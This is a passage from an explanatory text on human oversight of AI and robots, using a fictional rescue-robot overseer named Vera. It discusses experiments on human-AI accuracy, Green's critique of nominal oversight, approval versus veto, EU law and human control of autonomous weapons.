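| Combination against people alone | 0.64 better |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 better |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | 0.54 worse |

In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, so giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI scored 73, and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

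A short calculation shows what an overseer has to achieve. Suppose a decision has two options, one right and one wrong. If the overseer overrules the machine in a fraction f of cases, and a fraction s of those overrides are correct, accuracy changes by

f · s − f · (1 − s) = f · (2s − 1)

Oversight improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Someone who overrules the machine in 20 percent of cases and is right in 40 percent of those lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, the same loss as in the hotel review experiment.

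Explaining the AI's output or stating its confidence made no significant difference on average. Dividing the parts of a task between the human and the AI beforehand looked more promising, but only three experiments had tested it, and the average gain could have been due to chance.

AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the AI alone will now outperform people at more of these tasks. If the pattern still holds, giving a human the final say will reduce accuracy more often than it did in these experiments. But accuracy is only one reason for oversight. Suppose a robot makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions and one of them kills someone. With Vera checking, the team makes 8 mistakes and none is fatal. Her oversight lowers accuracy, but most people would want to keep it. The patients may also have a right to a human decision, even if it is slightly less accurate.

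### Green's objection to nominal oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants read the files of people awaiting trial, with or without a risk score from an algorithm. Those who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and could not reliably tell how accurate the algorithm was.

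In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and made two objections. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. The agency can then blame that human if something goes wrong.

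A rescue service could use Vera in this way. Suppose doctors complain that the robot's rule for choosing between patients ignores how long each can wait, and the service replies that Vera approves every choice. If she has four seconds per choice and sees only the robot's recommendation, her approval doesn't improve the rule, though it may end the argument about it.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency starts using the algorithm.

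Defenders of human oversight can reply that people often fail at it because the job is badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as work that should be designed as carefully as any other, and calls this part of the problem overlooked. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed that overseers are effective only if they have suitable intentions and can change the outcome, understand the situation and control their own behaviour. The bird pictures also show that a person with the final say can improve the result. Green could accept all of this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and doesn't claim that it never can.

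A second reply is that reviewing a system in advance can't replace someone who sees the individual case. The doctors who approve a rule for choosing patients won't know that Tomas has found a child behind a wall where the robot detected nobody. This is a good reason to keep a person on the spot, but that person's presence doesn't justify a bad rule. The service should first make sure the rule is acceptable given the oversight it will actually get, and then rely on Vera for the cases it doesn't fit.

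Better explanations, another common suggestion, can make nominal oversight more convincing without improving it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations can give people a misleading sense of control, for example by telling them why an algorithm decided against them when they can do nothing about the reason.

### What an overseer needs

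An overseer needs enough time to understand a decision and respond to it. Designers can find out how much by timing people in realistic trials, including people who are busy with something else when the alert comes. If the robot has to act sooner than that, a human veto won't work in practice, and the service has to either let the robot act alone, as with emergency braking, or not let it act.

People overseeing a robot need to know what it is doing and what it might be missing. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with robots. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight. But they also said control should not add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's activities. The robot should therefore report mainly what could change a person's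 decision.

Practice with the robot can help people understand it. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people operated a simulated rescue robot. For half of them, the robot could switch between manual and automatic control by itself, and it announced each switch with an alarm, speech and an on-screen message. Over five runs, these operators came to trust the robot more and felt that they understood it better. These are self-reports, however, and growing trust is dangerous if the operator has only seen the robot succeed, so training should also include cases in which it fails.

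A competent overseer needs to understand both the work and the machine. If the robot makes nearly all the triage decisions, Vera will slowly lose the skill she needs to correct it. The service could have her make some decisions before she sees the robot's recommendation, which would keep her in practice and show how often she and the robot disagree.

Vera also needs the authority to change the outcome, and finally, she must be able to use it without being punished. If her employer counts every stop as lost time, she is in much the same position as the app drivers who accepted unsafe rides to protect their accounts. The service should review her overrides to learn from them, but it should not discipline her for a reasonable one that turns out to be mistaken.

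An employer can test whether these conditions are enough in practice. Some airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags to check whether screeners are paying attention. A rescue service could do the same in exercises by adding wrong recommendations to the robot's output. If Vera catches 12 of 40, requiring her approval stops fewer than a third of such errors, and the service should not describe her as a reliable safeguard.

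### Approval, veto, limits and review

A person can oversee a robot by setting limits in advance, approving each action before it starts, vetoing an action while it is under way, or reviewing it afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What happens if the overseer doesn't respond | Decisions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The robot does nothing | Grave or contested decisions that can wait | Leaving one patient for another |
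| Veto during action | The robot carries on | Reversible actions slow enough to watch | Clearing loose rubble |
| Limits set in advance | The robot acts within its limits | Fast decisions with a narrow, measurable trigger | Cutting power when it detects gas |
| Review afterwards | The action has already had its effect | Frequent, minor decisions that people can correct later | Assigning routine jobs |

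Approval and veto differ most when the overseer is distracted. Suppose Idris fails to respond in time with probability m and always judges correctly when he does respond. Let b be the probability that the robot's plan is bad, H the harm of carrying out a bad plan, and L the loss from holding up a good one. A veto has an expected cost of m · b · H, because a bad plan goes ahead whenever he misses it. Approval has an expected cost of m · (1 − b) · L, because a good plan has to wait. Approval is better if

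b · H > (1 − b) · L

How often Idris is distracted doesn't affect whether approval is better. If 5 percent of the robot's plans are bad, approval is better when a bad plan does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a good one. Lifting a beam that might be supporting a wall easily meets that condition if the victim can wait a minute, but moving loose bricks usually doesn't.

The calculation assumes that asking for approval doesn't change how carefully Idris checks the plans. If the robot asks him 200 times a day and he has agreed to the last 150 plans, he may start approving them automatically. His approval would then take time without preventing mistakes. Teams should therefore reserve approval requests for the few decisions where a mistake would be grave.

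When a decision takes half a second, people can control it only by setting limits in advance, and those limits have to be tight. A one-minute limit on the robot's power cuts could be combined with a veto that lets Vera end a cut sooner. A review after each cut would show whether the limit should change.

The need for speed doesn't justify giving contested decisions to the robot if the urgency is avoidable. Rescuers may have to decide quickly which of two patients to treat first, but doctors, rescuers and the public can agree on a rule months earlier, like the one about heavy bleeding. Vera then only has to approve the result when the robot applies the rule. If the robot can't contact her, it should use a default that the service has chosen beforehand, such as staying with the first patient.

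### Oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers much of what an overseer needs. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

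The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so it would probably cover a robot that ranks victims for treatment and some robots that assign jobs. Neither article expressly protects an overseer whose employer punishes her for stopping the system. A designer can give Vera a stop button and a warning about automation bias without showing that she catches any errors, so Green's demand for evidence goes further than these articles.

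These duties do not yet apply. The EU Council gave final approval to changes in the Act in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The changes postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly delayed the duties and left the Act's problems in place. People who want stronger oversight object instead that hospitals and rescue services can use such systems for another year or more before the Act requires effective oversight.

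The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, deals with the physical safety of machines and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires machines that change their own behaviour to stay within the task and space their makers defined, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Autonomous mobile machines must have a function that lets a supervisor stop or restart them from a distance or move them to a safe position.

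Stopping a machine doesn't always undo its decision. If Vera stops the robot after it has cut the power, the saw may stay off. If a robot can block what people do, its designers need to provide a way to reverse the block as well as a way to stop the robot.

### Human control of weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so other rules govern armed robots. US Department of Defense policy, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Many autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include some defensive systems that people supervise.

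The United Nations has no binding rule specifically on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to agree on a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions do not bind states. Governments have also discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

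Scholars disagree about how soon before an attack a person must decide on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and others think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for selecting targets before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that today's commanders could meet the tracing condition, which would require them to understand the weapon's accuracy, how it behaves around civilians, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

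The dispute is easier to settle for some weapons than for others. Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, can fire without a human decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that navies use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A missile could sink the ship before a human approved the shot, and these limits leave little ambiguity about what to shoot.

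An attack on people in a town is different, because whether someone is a lawful target can change within minutes. A fighter may surrender, or a family may take shelter in the same building. A commander who authorises attacks on armed men in a district for the next six hours has used some judgement, but cannot know who will be there in the fifth hour. Limits set in advance are therefore not enough for such attacks. A person with current information and enough time to refuse should approve each one, and the weapon should not fire if the connection fails.
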